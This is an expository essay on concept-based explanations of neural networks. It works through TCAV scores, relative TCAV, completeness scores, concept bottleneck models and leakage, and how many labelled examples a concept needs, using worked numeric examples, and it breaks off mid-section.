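# Concept-based explanations of neural networks: choosing the concepts, collecting their examples and testing the results

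## How a concept becomes a measurable direction in a network

Concept-based explanations describe how a neural network arrives at its outputs in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can recognise in the inputs, such as stripes in a photograph, the gender of the person in it, or a bone spur in an x-ray. A practical difficulty with most of these methods is that someone has to name the concepts beforehand, collect examples of each, and check that a meaningless set of examples would not have given the same result. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which expresses the influence of a concept on a class of outputs as a number between 0 and 1.

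### From pixels to concepts

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class, such as zebra or fire engine. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights on labelled pictures until the scores fit the labels. The weights then stay fixed, and TCAV works only on networks that have already been trained.

An image network turns pixels into scores through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list before it. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. After its last convolutional layer, ResNet50, a standard image network, has 100,352 activations per picture, according to *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025). One can treat these activations as the coordinates of a point in a space of 100,352 dimensions, and then ask where in that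 space the striped pictures lie.

Earlier explanations mostly worked at the level of pixels. A saliency map measures how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed, and displays the result as a heatmap over the picture. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object in *α-TCAV* that a heatmap shows which location in the picture mattered, but not which pattern, shape or colour at that location. Kim and colleagues also objected that each map covers only one picture, so drawing a conclusion about a whole class requires inspecting many maps. Their other objection was that the analyst cannot choose what the map picks up. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, it is hard to know how much ears matter to the class "cat".

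Kim and colleagues also tested what people learn from saliency maps. They built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions roughly indicated whether it relied on the image or the caption. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw pictures with saliency maps from one network and rated how important the image and the caption had been. Their ratings gave the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. However, the dataset was artificial and the experiment covered two kinds of saliency map. The results are a good reason to distrust one's reading of a saliency map, but a weaker reason to prefer concepts, because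 no workers rated TCAV results for comparison.

### The steps of TCAV

To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, an analyst first collects two sets of pictures. The concept examples show striped things of any kind, and the random examples are pictures drawn without regard to stripes. Neither set has to come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of the classes the network predicts. The sets can be small. For some of their experiments, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

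The analyst then runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier on them to separate the concept examples from the random ones with a flat boundary, or hyperplane. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the concept examples. Moving a picture's activations in this direction shifts them away from "random" and towards "striped".

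Kim and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a straight direction because earlier work had found that linear combinations of activations often carry meaningful information. They checked their CAVs in several ways, including measuring how accurately the linear classifier sorted examples it had not been fitted on. Accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and rose towards the later layers for objects and people. These results support the assumption but do not show that it holds for every concept. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, mention a later method by Crabbé and van der Schaar that replaces the vector with a curved region to allow for concepts that don't fit a straight direction.

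The held-out examples matter because, with 100,352 coordinates and perhaps sixty pictures on each side, a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets of pictures, whatever they show. A random set of images will therefore also yield a CAV, as Kim and colleagues warn, and one cannot tell from the vector alone that it is meaningless.

Even a good CAV only establishes that information about stripes is present at the layer. Whether the zebra score depends on that information is a separate matter, and the sensitivity is meant to settle it. Write $a_l(x)$ for the activations of input $x$ at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the remainder of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the CAV of concept $C$, scaled to length one. The sensitivity is

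$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = v_C^l \cdot \nabla h_{l,k}(a_l(x)) .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. The dot product multiplies the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the rate at which the class score changes when the activations move a very small distance along the CAV. Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, explains the sign by the angle between the CAV and the gradient, which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, the sensitivity is positive and a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score; if it is more than 90 degrees, the step lowers the score.

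So far there is one sensitivity for each picture. To get a statement about the class, TCAV takes all the available inputs $X_k$ with the label $k$ and counts how many have a positive sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\text{number of inputs in } X_k \text{ with positive } S_{C,k,l}}{\text{number of all inputs in } X_k} .$$

This share is the TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau take a score near 1 to mean that the concept pushes the prediction towards the class, a score near 0.5 to mean that it has no consistent effect, and a low score to mean that it has a strong negative effect. However, the score doesn't measure the size of the effect, because the formula uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Schnoor and colleagues describe it as an average of yes-or-no votes. They also point out that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as "no", so a concept with no influence on any picture would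 get the same score of 0 as a concept that lowers the class score in all of them. Kim and colleagues knew that the sizes could also be used, but chose the count because it is easy to interpret.

Applied to two widely used image networks, the procedure showed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as expected. A less comfortable result was that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not among the networks' training labels.

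### An example with two activations

The arithmetic is easy to follow in an invented network whose chosen layer has only two activations. The example computes the CAV by subtracting the mean of the random examples from the mean of the concept examples. This is simpler than fitting a classifier, and Schnoor and colleagues list it among the standard methods. Schmalwasser and colleagues instead subtract the mean of all the examples together, which gives the same direction when the two sets are equally large. They show that the result matches that of the usual linear classifier (a support vector machine) if there are many more activations than examples and both sets follow bell-shaped distributions with equal spread in every direction. These are strong assumptions, but in their experiments the two methods produced similar vectors, and subtracting means was far quicker.

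Three striped pictures have the activations (4, 6), (5, 7) and (6, 5), and three random pictures have (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). The means are (5, 6) and (2, 2). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the CAV scaled to length one is (0.6, 0.8). A line perpendicular to the CAV through (3.5, 4), the midpoint of the two means, separates all the striped pictures from all the random ones.

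For each of five zebra pictures, we compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the two activations and use it to calculate the sensitivity.

| Zebra picture | Gradient | Gradient times CAV | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −0.6) | 0.6 − 0.48 | 0.12 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 | 1.0 | yes |
| 4 | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 | −1.0 | no |
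| 5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 | yes |

Four of the five directional derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8. For the first picture, moving the activations by 0.01 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.02. Li reads a score of 0.8 as meaning that the concept positively influences 80% of the predictions for the class. That is a fair shorthand, but the influence is the effect of a tiny step in the activations, not of adding stripes to a picture or removing them.

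The second picture has a sensitivity of only 0.12, yet it counts for as much as the first. Suppose the analyst had happened to draw a random picture with activations (5, 1) in place of the one with (2, 1). The random mean moves to (3, 2), the difference of the means becomes (2, 4), and after scaling the second sensitivity is about −0.09. The other four signs stay as they were. The score drops to 3/5 = 0.6, with the same network, the same striped pictures and the same zebras. One picture in three is a much larger change than one in sixty, of course, but Wenkmann and Garreau report that real analyses have the same trouble, and that a practitioner may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. (A run is one fitting of a CAV, with its own draw of random examples, and the score that comes out of it.)

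### Concepts built into the network

TCAV is a post hoc method, meaning that it analyses a network after training. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) contrasts this approach with models that use the concepts to make the prediction. The main example is the concept bottleneck model, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). In this model, $g$ turns the input into a value for each listed concept, and $f$ computes the label from those values alone, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can overwrite that one value and let $f$ recompute the severity of the arthritis, which TCAV does not allow. However, the training data need concept labels as well as final labels. Koh and colleagues had 10 clinical concepts for 36,369 knee x-rays and 112 attributes,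 such as wing colour, for 11,788 photographs of birds. The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the best versions had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network, and on the birds, the best version misclassified 19.9%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. A post hoc method can only find concepts that the network has learned. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of the ordinary bird network, much as TCAV does, the classifiers got the attributes wrong 9.3% of the time, against about 3% for the bottleneck models.

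### What an analyst has to supply

A TCAV score of 0.8 means little if a random concept (a set of random examples treated as a concept) would have scored as high. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the run with fresh random examples and apply a significance test to the scores. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), who applied TCAV to recordings of brain activity in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, write it as a TCAV score of 0.5. The p-value is the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test were correct (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). People often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, an error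 that Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn against in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and with the customary cut-off of 0.05, each test of a true null hypothesis has a 5% chance of producing one (*Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*).

In practice, TCAV requires a concept list, examples, a test and computing time. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the open-source software library Captum, shows how much is needed for a single class. The analyst has to choose the concepts before running anything, and the tutorial uses three (striped, zigzagged and dotted). The examples are 120 pictures for each concept, four random sets of 120 pictures each, and 50 pictures of zebras. In the first two runs, "striped" scores between 0.98 and 1.0 at all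 three layers examined, meaning that at most one zebra picture in 50 had a non-positive sensitivity. The test, which uses a cut-off of 0.05, pairs the striped pictures with each of the four random sets, and one random set with each of the other three. Each pair needs a classifier at each of the three layers, so testing one concept for one class takes 21 classifiers.

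## What has to be specified in advance, and what an incomplete list hides

Before running the software, the analyst in the Captum tutorial chose to test whether stripes affect the zebra score at three particular layers. Any TCAV score depends on five choices: which concepts to list, how broad to make each one, what to contrast the concept examples with, which layer to use and which class to test. The software will compute a score for any combination of these choices, and the score doesn't show whether the combination was a good one.

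### Five choices before the first run

The concept list is the least restricted of the five, since it can include anything one can illustrate with examples. Deciding how finely to divide the concepts is harder. For the class "suit", Kim and colleagues tested bolo ties, Windsor ties and bow ties as three separate concepts. A single "tie" concept would have needed fewer pictures, but if bow ties raised the score for "suit" and bolo ties lowered it, the two effects could cancel and ties would look irrelevant.

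A broad concept can include things the analyst did not intend. Kim and colleagues fitted a CAV to pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits. If that CAV had a high TCAV score for some class, an analyst could not tell whether the network responded to executives or to their clothes. Narrower concepts reduce this problem, but they make the list longer, every entry needs its own examples, and people can use only so many concepts.

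The choice of layer can also change the result. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, stripes already influenced the zebra score in the earlier layers, whereas the influence of a racial concept on the class "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output. At one intermediate layer, even "dotted" scored highly for zebras until the significance test removed it. There is no firm rule for choosing a layer. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) start at the layer closest to the prediction and work backwards until they reach one that the user is happy with. This order is sensible because later layers encode more abstract concepts, but a user who stops when the results look right is choosing the layer that matches their expectations.

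Finally, each score applies to only one class. Kim and colleagues studied a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a relatively high score for grade 1, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. An analyst who had tested only the higher grades would have missed the unexpected score for grade 1.

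### Relative TCAV

A CAV is usually trained against random pictures, so the CAV for "striped" points from pictures in general towards striped ones. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To make such concepts easier to tell apart, Kim and colleagues compare them directly in relative TCAV. They train the linear classifier to separate examples of a concept $C$ from examples of a rival concept $D$, which yields a direction $v_{C,D}^l$ pointing from $D$ towards $C$. With three textures, the contrast for "striped" consists of the dotted and meshed pictures together, and likewise for the other two. The formulas for the sensitivity and the score stay the same.

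The invented network with two activations shows how much the result depends on which pictures the striped ones are contrasted with. Its striped pictures had mean activations of (5, 6) and its random pictures (2, 2). We can suppose that dotted pictures have a mean of (8, 2) and use the same five zebras as before.

| Contrast | CAV | Sensitivities of the five zebras | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
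| Striped against random | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0, 0.12, 1.0, −1.0, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Dotted against random | (1, 0) | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Striped against dotted | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4, −1.08, 2.2, −2.2, 0.1 | 0.4 |

Stripes and dots both score 0.8 against random pictures, yet stripes score only 0.4 against dots. These scores are consistent because they compare stripes with different things. A small step from pictures in general towards striped ones raises the zebra score for four of the five zebras, while a small step from dotted pictures towards striped ones raises it for only two.

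Relative scores don't show how much a network uses either of the two concepts being compared. Swapping the concepts reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity, so the two scores add up to 1 (unless some sensitivity is exactly zero). One concept therefore scores high whenever the other scores low, even if the network hardly uses either. Two concepts that both matter a great deal may each score near 0.5. The scores that Kim and colleagues present for their two standard image networks, including those for zebras and aprons, are relative. They rank stripes above the other textures in the comparison, but don't show how stripes compare with anything outside it.

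### The argument from omission

This brings us to the main objection to naming the concepts in advance. It goes as follows:

1. TCAV gives scores only to the concepts on the list.
2. The network may rely on properties that are not on the list.
3. The scores of the listed concepts would look the same whether or not it does.
4. Therefore, a report in which every listed concept scores as expected does not show that nothing else matters.

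Premise 1 is true by construction. Kim and colleagues themselves write that an interpretation will "unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts".

Premise 2 is a plausible empirical claim. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, illustrate it with a tiger classifier that may depend more on a bushy background than on the tiger's stripes, and with Samoyed dogs that a network misclassifies as wolves because of the snow behind them. Yeh and colleagues found an actual example when they used an algorithm to look for patterns in the activations of a network trained on 50 classes of animals. One pattern corresponded to grass and was important for the classes "squirrel", "rabbit" and "bobcat".

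Premise 3 is less obvious, and a zebra classifier that relies on savannah backgrounds can test it. Suppose a layer has an activation $s$ for stripes and an activation $b$ for savannah. Three networks compute the zebra score from this layer as $2s$, $2s + 5b$ and $5b$. The analyst's list contains only textures, and the CAV for "striped" points exactly along $s$. In the networks $2s$ and $2s + 5b$, the sensitivity to stripes is 2 for every picture, so "striped" scores 1.0 in both. But the network $2s + 5b$ gives an antelope on the savannah ($s = 0$, $b = 1$) a zebra score of 5, and a zebra in a stable ($s = 1$, $b = 0$) only 2. Comparing the sizes of the sensitivities as well as their signs would not distinguish the two networks, because the sizes are also identical. TCAV scores also do not add up to a fixed total, so the analyst cannot infer a strong influence from the background from the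 texture scores.

For the network $5b$, however, premise 3 is false. Its sensitivity to stripes is zero, so "striped" scores 0. An analyst who sees such a low score for a concept that ought to matter can tell that something is wrong. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they printed captions on pictures. Their networks sometimes relied on the caption to recognise cucumbers, and the score for the cucumber image itself was lower when the captions in the training data were more reliable.

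The warning depends on clean examples. If many of the striped pictures show zebras in the wild, the CAV for "striped" might be (0.8, 0.6) rather than (1, 0). The sensitivity in the network $5b$ is then 5 × 0.6 = 3, and "striped" scores 1.0 in a network that ignores stripes. So premise 3 holds both when the network uses the listed concept alongside something else and when the omitted property appears in many of the concept examples, and neither situation seems unusual.

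Adding "savannah" to the list would expose the problem, but the analyst has to think of it first. Yeh and colleagues warn that concepts suggested by people may encode confirmation bias. Someone who believes that zebra classifiers rely on texture will list textures, find that stripes score highly, and take that as confirmation.

### The auditor with a definite question

A defender of TCAV can reply that the argument criticises the method for failing at a task that many users do not need it for. An auditor who asks whether gender affects the class "apron" is testing a specific hypothesis and needs only gender on the list. Adding stripes or savannah would not improve the answer. Kim and colleagues count the free choice of concepts among the goals of their method, under the name "customization". It is an advantage here because an algorithm that searches for patterns on its own may never return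 gender.

Kim and colleagues got some of their best results this way. Earlier researchers had noticed that a network associated ping-pong balls with people of a particular race. Others had generated pictures of what a network responds to as a dumbbell and found an arm attached to it. Kim and colleagues used TCAV to measure both associations. In the retinopathy study, the concepts came from the signs doctors use for diagnosis. When the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted saw the aneurysm result, she said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

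I think the reply works for questions of this kind, but it does not refute the argument from omission, which concerns everything else the network might use. It also makes the method depend on good hypotheses. For ping-pong balls and dumbbells, someone had already found the suspicious property by other means before measuring it with TCAV, and for retinopathy there were established diagnostic criteria. Neither source covers an artefact that no one has noticed yet. An auditor can therefore report that a test found no effect of gender on a class, but not that the classifier is free of bias.

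### The completeness score

A list that leaves out something important should be a poor basis for reproducing the network's predictions. Yeh and colleagues turn this idea into a completeness score, which applies to a whole list of concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ at once. They first reduce the activations of each input to a set of similarities $v_c(x)$. For every part of the picture, these are the dot products of the activations with each concept vector, with small values set to zero and the rest rescaled. A small network $g$, trained for this purpose, then reconstructs activations from the similarities alone. The remainder of the original network, $h$, turns the reconstructed activations into a prediction. The completeness score compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of the original network $f$:

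$$\eta_f(c_1, \dots, c_m) = \frac{\sup_g P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\right] - a_r}{P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right] - a_r} .$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a correct prediction on validation data, $\sup_g$ means taking the best possible $g$, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose there are ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time, and the network is right 90% of the time. If the list of textures allows 50% accuracy, its completeness is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means they are as good as the full activations. Yeh and colleagues obtained 0.97 with only four discovered concepts for a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

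Yeh and colleagues point out that ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still be far from sufficient to explain the predictions. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) therefore suggests calculating the completeness score after TCAV and labelling more concepts if it is too low. Yeh and colleagues also average how much each concept adds to the completeness of every possible subset of the others. Unlike TCAV scores, these averages add up to the completeness of the full list.

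However, a low score does not show which concepts are missing, or how many. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which each of $m$ concepts is present in half of the inputs, independently of the others, and the network outputs "yes" if the number of concepts present is odd. Anyone who knows whether each concept but one is present can still only guess the output, so $m - 1$ concepts have a completeness of 0 and all $m$ have a completeness of 1. An analyst who added concepts one at a time would see no improvement until the last one, and might well give up before reaching it.

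A high score can mislead as well, and the simplest case shows why. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) considers a single concept that is either present or absent ($c(x) = 1$ or $-1$) and a classifier $h$ that answers yes or no ($h(x) = 1$ or $-1$). The main term of the completeness score then becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell = 1, -1} \left| E[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell] \right| \cdot \Pr(c(x) = \ell) ,$$

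where $E$ is the average answer. This is simply how often one could guess the classifier's answer from the presence or absence of the concept.

Suppose a classifier answers "zebra" whenever the background is savannah and ignores stripes. Of 100 pictures, 40 have stripes and 60 don't, and savannah appears in 36 of the striped pictures and 6 of the others. Counting "zebra" as 1 and any other answer as −1, the average answer is (36 − 4)/40 = 0.8 with stripes and (6 − 54)/60 = −0.8 without, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.9. Stripes predict the answer in 90 of the 100 pictures, although the classifier does not use them. Completeness measures whether the listed concepts carry enough information to recover the predictions, which they can do even if the network doesn't use that information. Omitting a property from the list may therefore not lower the score much if the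 property usually accompanies a listed one, as savannah accompanies stripes. TCAV with clean examples would have given "striped" a score of 0 here, so both scores are worth computing.

A longer list of concepts also raises the completeness score. One layer that Yeh and colleagues describe has 512 activations for each part of the picture. Without the trimming and rescaling, the dot products with 512 linearly independent concept vectors would be enough to reconstruct those activations exactly, whatever the vectors meant. A completeness of 0.97 is therefore much more impressive for four concepts than for several hundred.

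### Incomplete lists in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has to compute the label from the listed concepts, so a missing concept affects the prediction itself. The design assumes that the image contains no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this assumption typically fails in practice. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a list without "scales", which makes reptiles hard to recognise. Concept labels are expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a later task will need.

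Koh and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy on bird photographs, but their list of concepts was complete, so the result is a poor guide to the loss with an incomplete list. Espinosa Zarlenga explains that the 112 attributes fully describe the species because the dataset gives each species its own fixed profile of attributes.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) removed a significant fraction of the concepts from several datasets. They trained the final part of the model, which computes the label, on the true values of the remaining concepts, so mistakes in recognising concepts could not affect the results. Accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.836 on the bird dataset and from 0.999 to 0.840 on a dataset of benign and malignant skin lesions. Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of the 28 groups of bird attributes, which left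 22 attributes, and had the model recognise them from photographs. A bottleneck model whose final part had learned from the true attributes reached only 47.61% accuracy.

Many bottleneck models avoid part of this loss through leakage, where the value for a concept carries information that does not belong to the concept. The value is often a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Both 0.91 and 0.97 mean that a bird has black wings, but the model can learn to output different values for different species. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model whose value for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male".

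Parisini and colleagues measure this leakage for concept $i$ as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\left(0,\; I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\right)}{H(y)} ,$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's value for the concept, $c_i$ the true value and $y$ the label. The mutual information $I$ is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label. The measure is positive if the model's value for "black wings" reveals more about the species than the actual colour of the wings does. Together with a similar measure for information about other concepts, it showed more leakage with incomplete lists in 14 of the 15 comparisons that Parisini and colleagues made.

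Leakage defeats the purpose of the bottleneck, because people can no longer tell what a concept value stands for. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list of concepts, so the value for tumour grade may come to encode that too. A clinician who corrects the grade then also changes the hidden information, and the recommendation shifts for reasons unrelated to the grade.

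The accuracy of the concept values does not reveal the problem. On a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained two models with perfect accuracy on both concepts and labels. When they replaced the concept values with the true ones, one model's accuracy stayed the same, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points. Both models used the same list and differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts.

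One response to an incomplete list is to convert the concept values to yes or no and train the two parts of the model separately. This rules out leakage as Parisini and colleagues define it, but the loss of accuracy remains. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, however, Sinha and Zhang (2025) report that yes-or-no values leak more than graded ones, but Espinosa Zarlenga reads the experiments they cite as showing a problem with graded values. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking the list before building the model, by training several classifiers on the true concept values. If even the most flexible classifier is not accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based model with those data.

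Espinosa Zarlenga argues, by contrast, that some leakage is desirable if the list is incomplete. In an experiment with 22 bird attributes, he added 500 activations with no assigned meaning to the bottleneck. He also added a term to the training objective that penalises wrong labels when all the listed concepts have their true values, so that the model keeps responding to corrections. Accuracy rose from 47.61% to 73.31%, and the model recognised the listed concepts about as well as before. On average, 4.31 of each species' five largest weights were the same as in the strict bottleneck model, compared with only 2.01 without the extra term. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45.

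These results are good evidence that people can correct a model despite leakage. They are less reassuring for someone who wants to know what the model relies on, because most of the 26 additional percentage points presumably come from the 500 unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with the same list would give an equally partial explanation and be less accurate. That is true, but the strict model's low accuracy at least makes it obvious that the list is incomplete, while a TCAV report on an accurate network includes no comparable sign.

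## Collecting the examples: labour, sample size and quality

An analyst who notices that savannah is missing from the concept list still needs pictures of savannah to test that concept with TCAV. TCAV needs tens or hundreds of examples per concept, whereas a concept bottleneck model needs a label for every concept on every training input.

### How many examples a CAV needs

Kim and colleagues conclude from their test of dumbbells and arms that 30 pictures per concept are enough in some cases. That conclusion is fair, but the test was easy because the link between dumbbells and arms was already known. A set of 30 also leaves few pictures for checking the CAV. Kim and colleagues test their linear classifiers on held-out pictures amounting to a third of the training set, which is seven or eight pictures out of 30, so each mistake lowers the measured accuracy on the concept examples by about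 13 percentage points.

Others use more examples per concept. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, have about 50 on average. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60, and Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) use 100 to 300 in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*.

Only one of these figures, the recommendation of 60, comes from an experiment on sample size. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs by subtracting means at a late layer of three image networks, varying the number of concept examples and random examples together. They measured how accurately each CAV separated the two kinds of picture. Accuracy remained high in all three networks with more than 60 examples of each kind. Because both numbers changed at once, the experiment doesn't show whether an analyst with 30 concept examples could compensate with extra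 random ones.

A simple model gives a partial answer. Suppose the layer has $d$ activations, the true means of the concept examples and random examples lie a distance $\Delta$ apart, and each activation varies independently around its mean with variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ concept examples and $N$ random examples, the cosine of the angle between the estimated CAV and the true direction is roughly

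$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\Delta^2 + d\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right)}} .$$

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. Suppose, for example, that $d\sigma^2$ is 60 times $\Delta^2$.

| Concept examples | Random examples | Cosine with the true direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 30 | unlimited | 0.58 | 55° |
| 60 | 60 | 0.58 | 55° |
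| 120 | 120 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 300 | 300 | 0.85 | 32° |

In this model, 30 concept examples with unlimited random examples are exactly as good as 60 of each. Any further improvement requires more concept examples, because the term $1/n$ remains however large $N$ becomes.

The model also shows why accuracy is a weak criterion for choosing a sample size. With 100,000 activations and the same ratio, the means lie about 41 standard deviations apart, so a CAV that is 63 degrees off would still sort practically every new picture correctly. Real activations are less regular, but Schmalwasser and colleagues found something similar in ResNet50. CAVs from the usual linear classifier sorted pictures with an average accuracy of 87%, yet two CAVs for the same 60 concept examples, fitted against different random examples, had an average cosine of only 0.40. Computing the CAVs by subtracting means instead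 raised the cosine to 0.82 at almost the same accuracy. So 60 examples seem to be enough to recognise a concept, but the experiment did not test whether they are enough for a stable TCAV score.

### A label for every training input

Concept bottleneck models need a label for each concept on each input. The bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used has 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, which makes 3,677,856 labels. They kept only the 112 attributes that are predominantly present in at least ten species, according to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which still leaves 1,320,256 labels. The 36,369 knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts each, required another 363,690.

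With 60 pictures per concept, TCAV could cover the same 112 bird attributes with 6,720 pictures, about 200 times fewer than the number of labels a bottleneck model needs. The difference matters most when a list of attributes turns out to be incomplete. To add one attribute, a TCAV user needs another 60 pictures, while a bottleneck model's builder has to label all 11,788 photographs for it and retrain the network. Sinha and Zhang describe the human effort of this labelling as enormous and say it limits how far such models can scale, but they do not quantify it.

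Because the attributes are fixed for each species, the 1.3 million bird labels follow from only 200 × 112 = 22,400 facts about species. This makes the labels consistent, but a photograph may not show every attribute it is labelled with. A bird facing the camera gets a label for its tail even if the tail is out of sight, and a model can predict that label correctly by recognising the species and inferring the tail. Sinha and Zhang report an experiment by Raman and colleagues in which bottleneck models kept predicting a concept after the experimenters masked the part of the picture that showed it. Labels that ignore visibility would encourage this, although Sinha and Zhang do not identify them as the cause.

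### Borrowed labels

Many analysts avoid labelling by using pictures that others have labelled for a different purpose. Bau and colleagues assembled Broden in 2017 from four existing datasets: OpenSurfaces, the Describable Textures Dataset, ADE20k and Pascal. The last two supplied objects and their parts. Broden covers almost 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and types of scene.

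The number of examples for these concepts varies widely around the average of 50. The frequencies that Ramaswamy and colleagues give imply that ADE20k has about 3,300 pictures with a chair but only about 100 with a dog, while Pascal, which is half the size, has about 1,200 with a dog. Researchers may therefore find too few pictures to test a rare concept, and they will find none for a concept that the dataset doesn't list. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, researchers have chosen datasets for concept-based explanations almost entirely by whether labels were available.

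Labels that require expertise are scarcer still. Liu, Nishida and colleagues (2026) face the same shortage in *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts*, which is about recognising biomedical concepts in text rather than explaining networks. One of their corpora consists of 228 abstracts labelled by hand with abnormalities from a standard medical vocabulary. Its 1,423 labels cover 431 of the vocabulary's 18,354 concepts (2.35%), an average of 3.3 labels per covered concept. A second corpus, of 3,621 passages, covers the same small share of another vocabulary, with about 11 labels per covered concept. Both averages are far below 60. Liu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the expertise and time that annotation demands. The annotation guidelines for the second corpus are 47 pages long.

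Even careful annotators miss concepts. Liu and colleagues inspected 20 passages from the second corpus, to which the annotators had assigned 37 concepts. A language model had proposed 104 others, which counted as errors because they were not among the official labels. The researchers found that the text supported about 18 of these (17.3%).

Medical records sometimes make concept examples less laborious to collect. For a network that classifies chest x-rays, Schmalwasser and colleagues collected examples by running a labelling program over the radiologists' written reports. The CAVs separated the concept examples from other x-rays with an accuracy of 72%, compared with averages of 82% to 95% for Broden concepts in eight general image networks. The networks and concepts differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

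### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Some labelling mistakes do surprisingly little harm to a CAV. Let $\mu_C$ be the mean activations of pictures that show the concept and $\mu_R$ the mean of pictures that don't. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the random examples shows the concept after all, subtracting the means gives

$$\mu_C - \left[(1-\varepsilon)\mu_R + \varepsilon\mu_C\right] = (1-\varepsilon)(\mu_C - \mu_R) .$$

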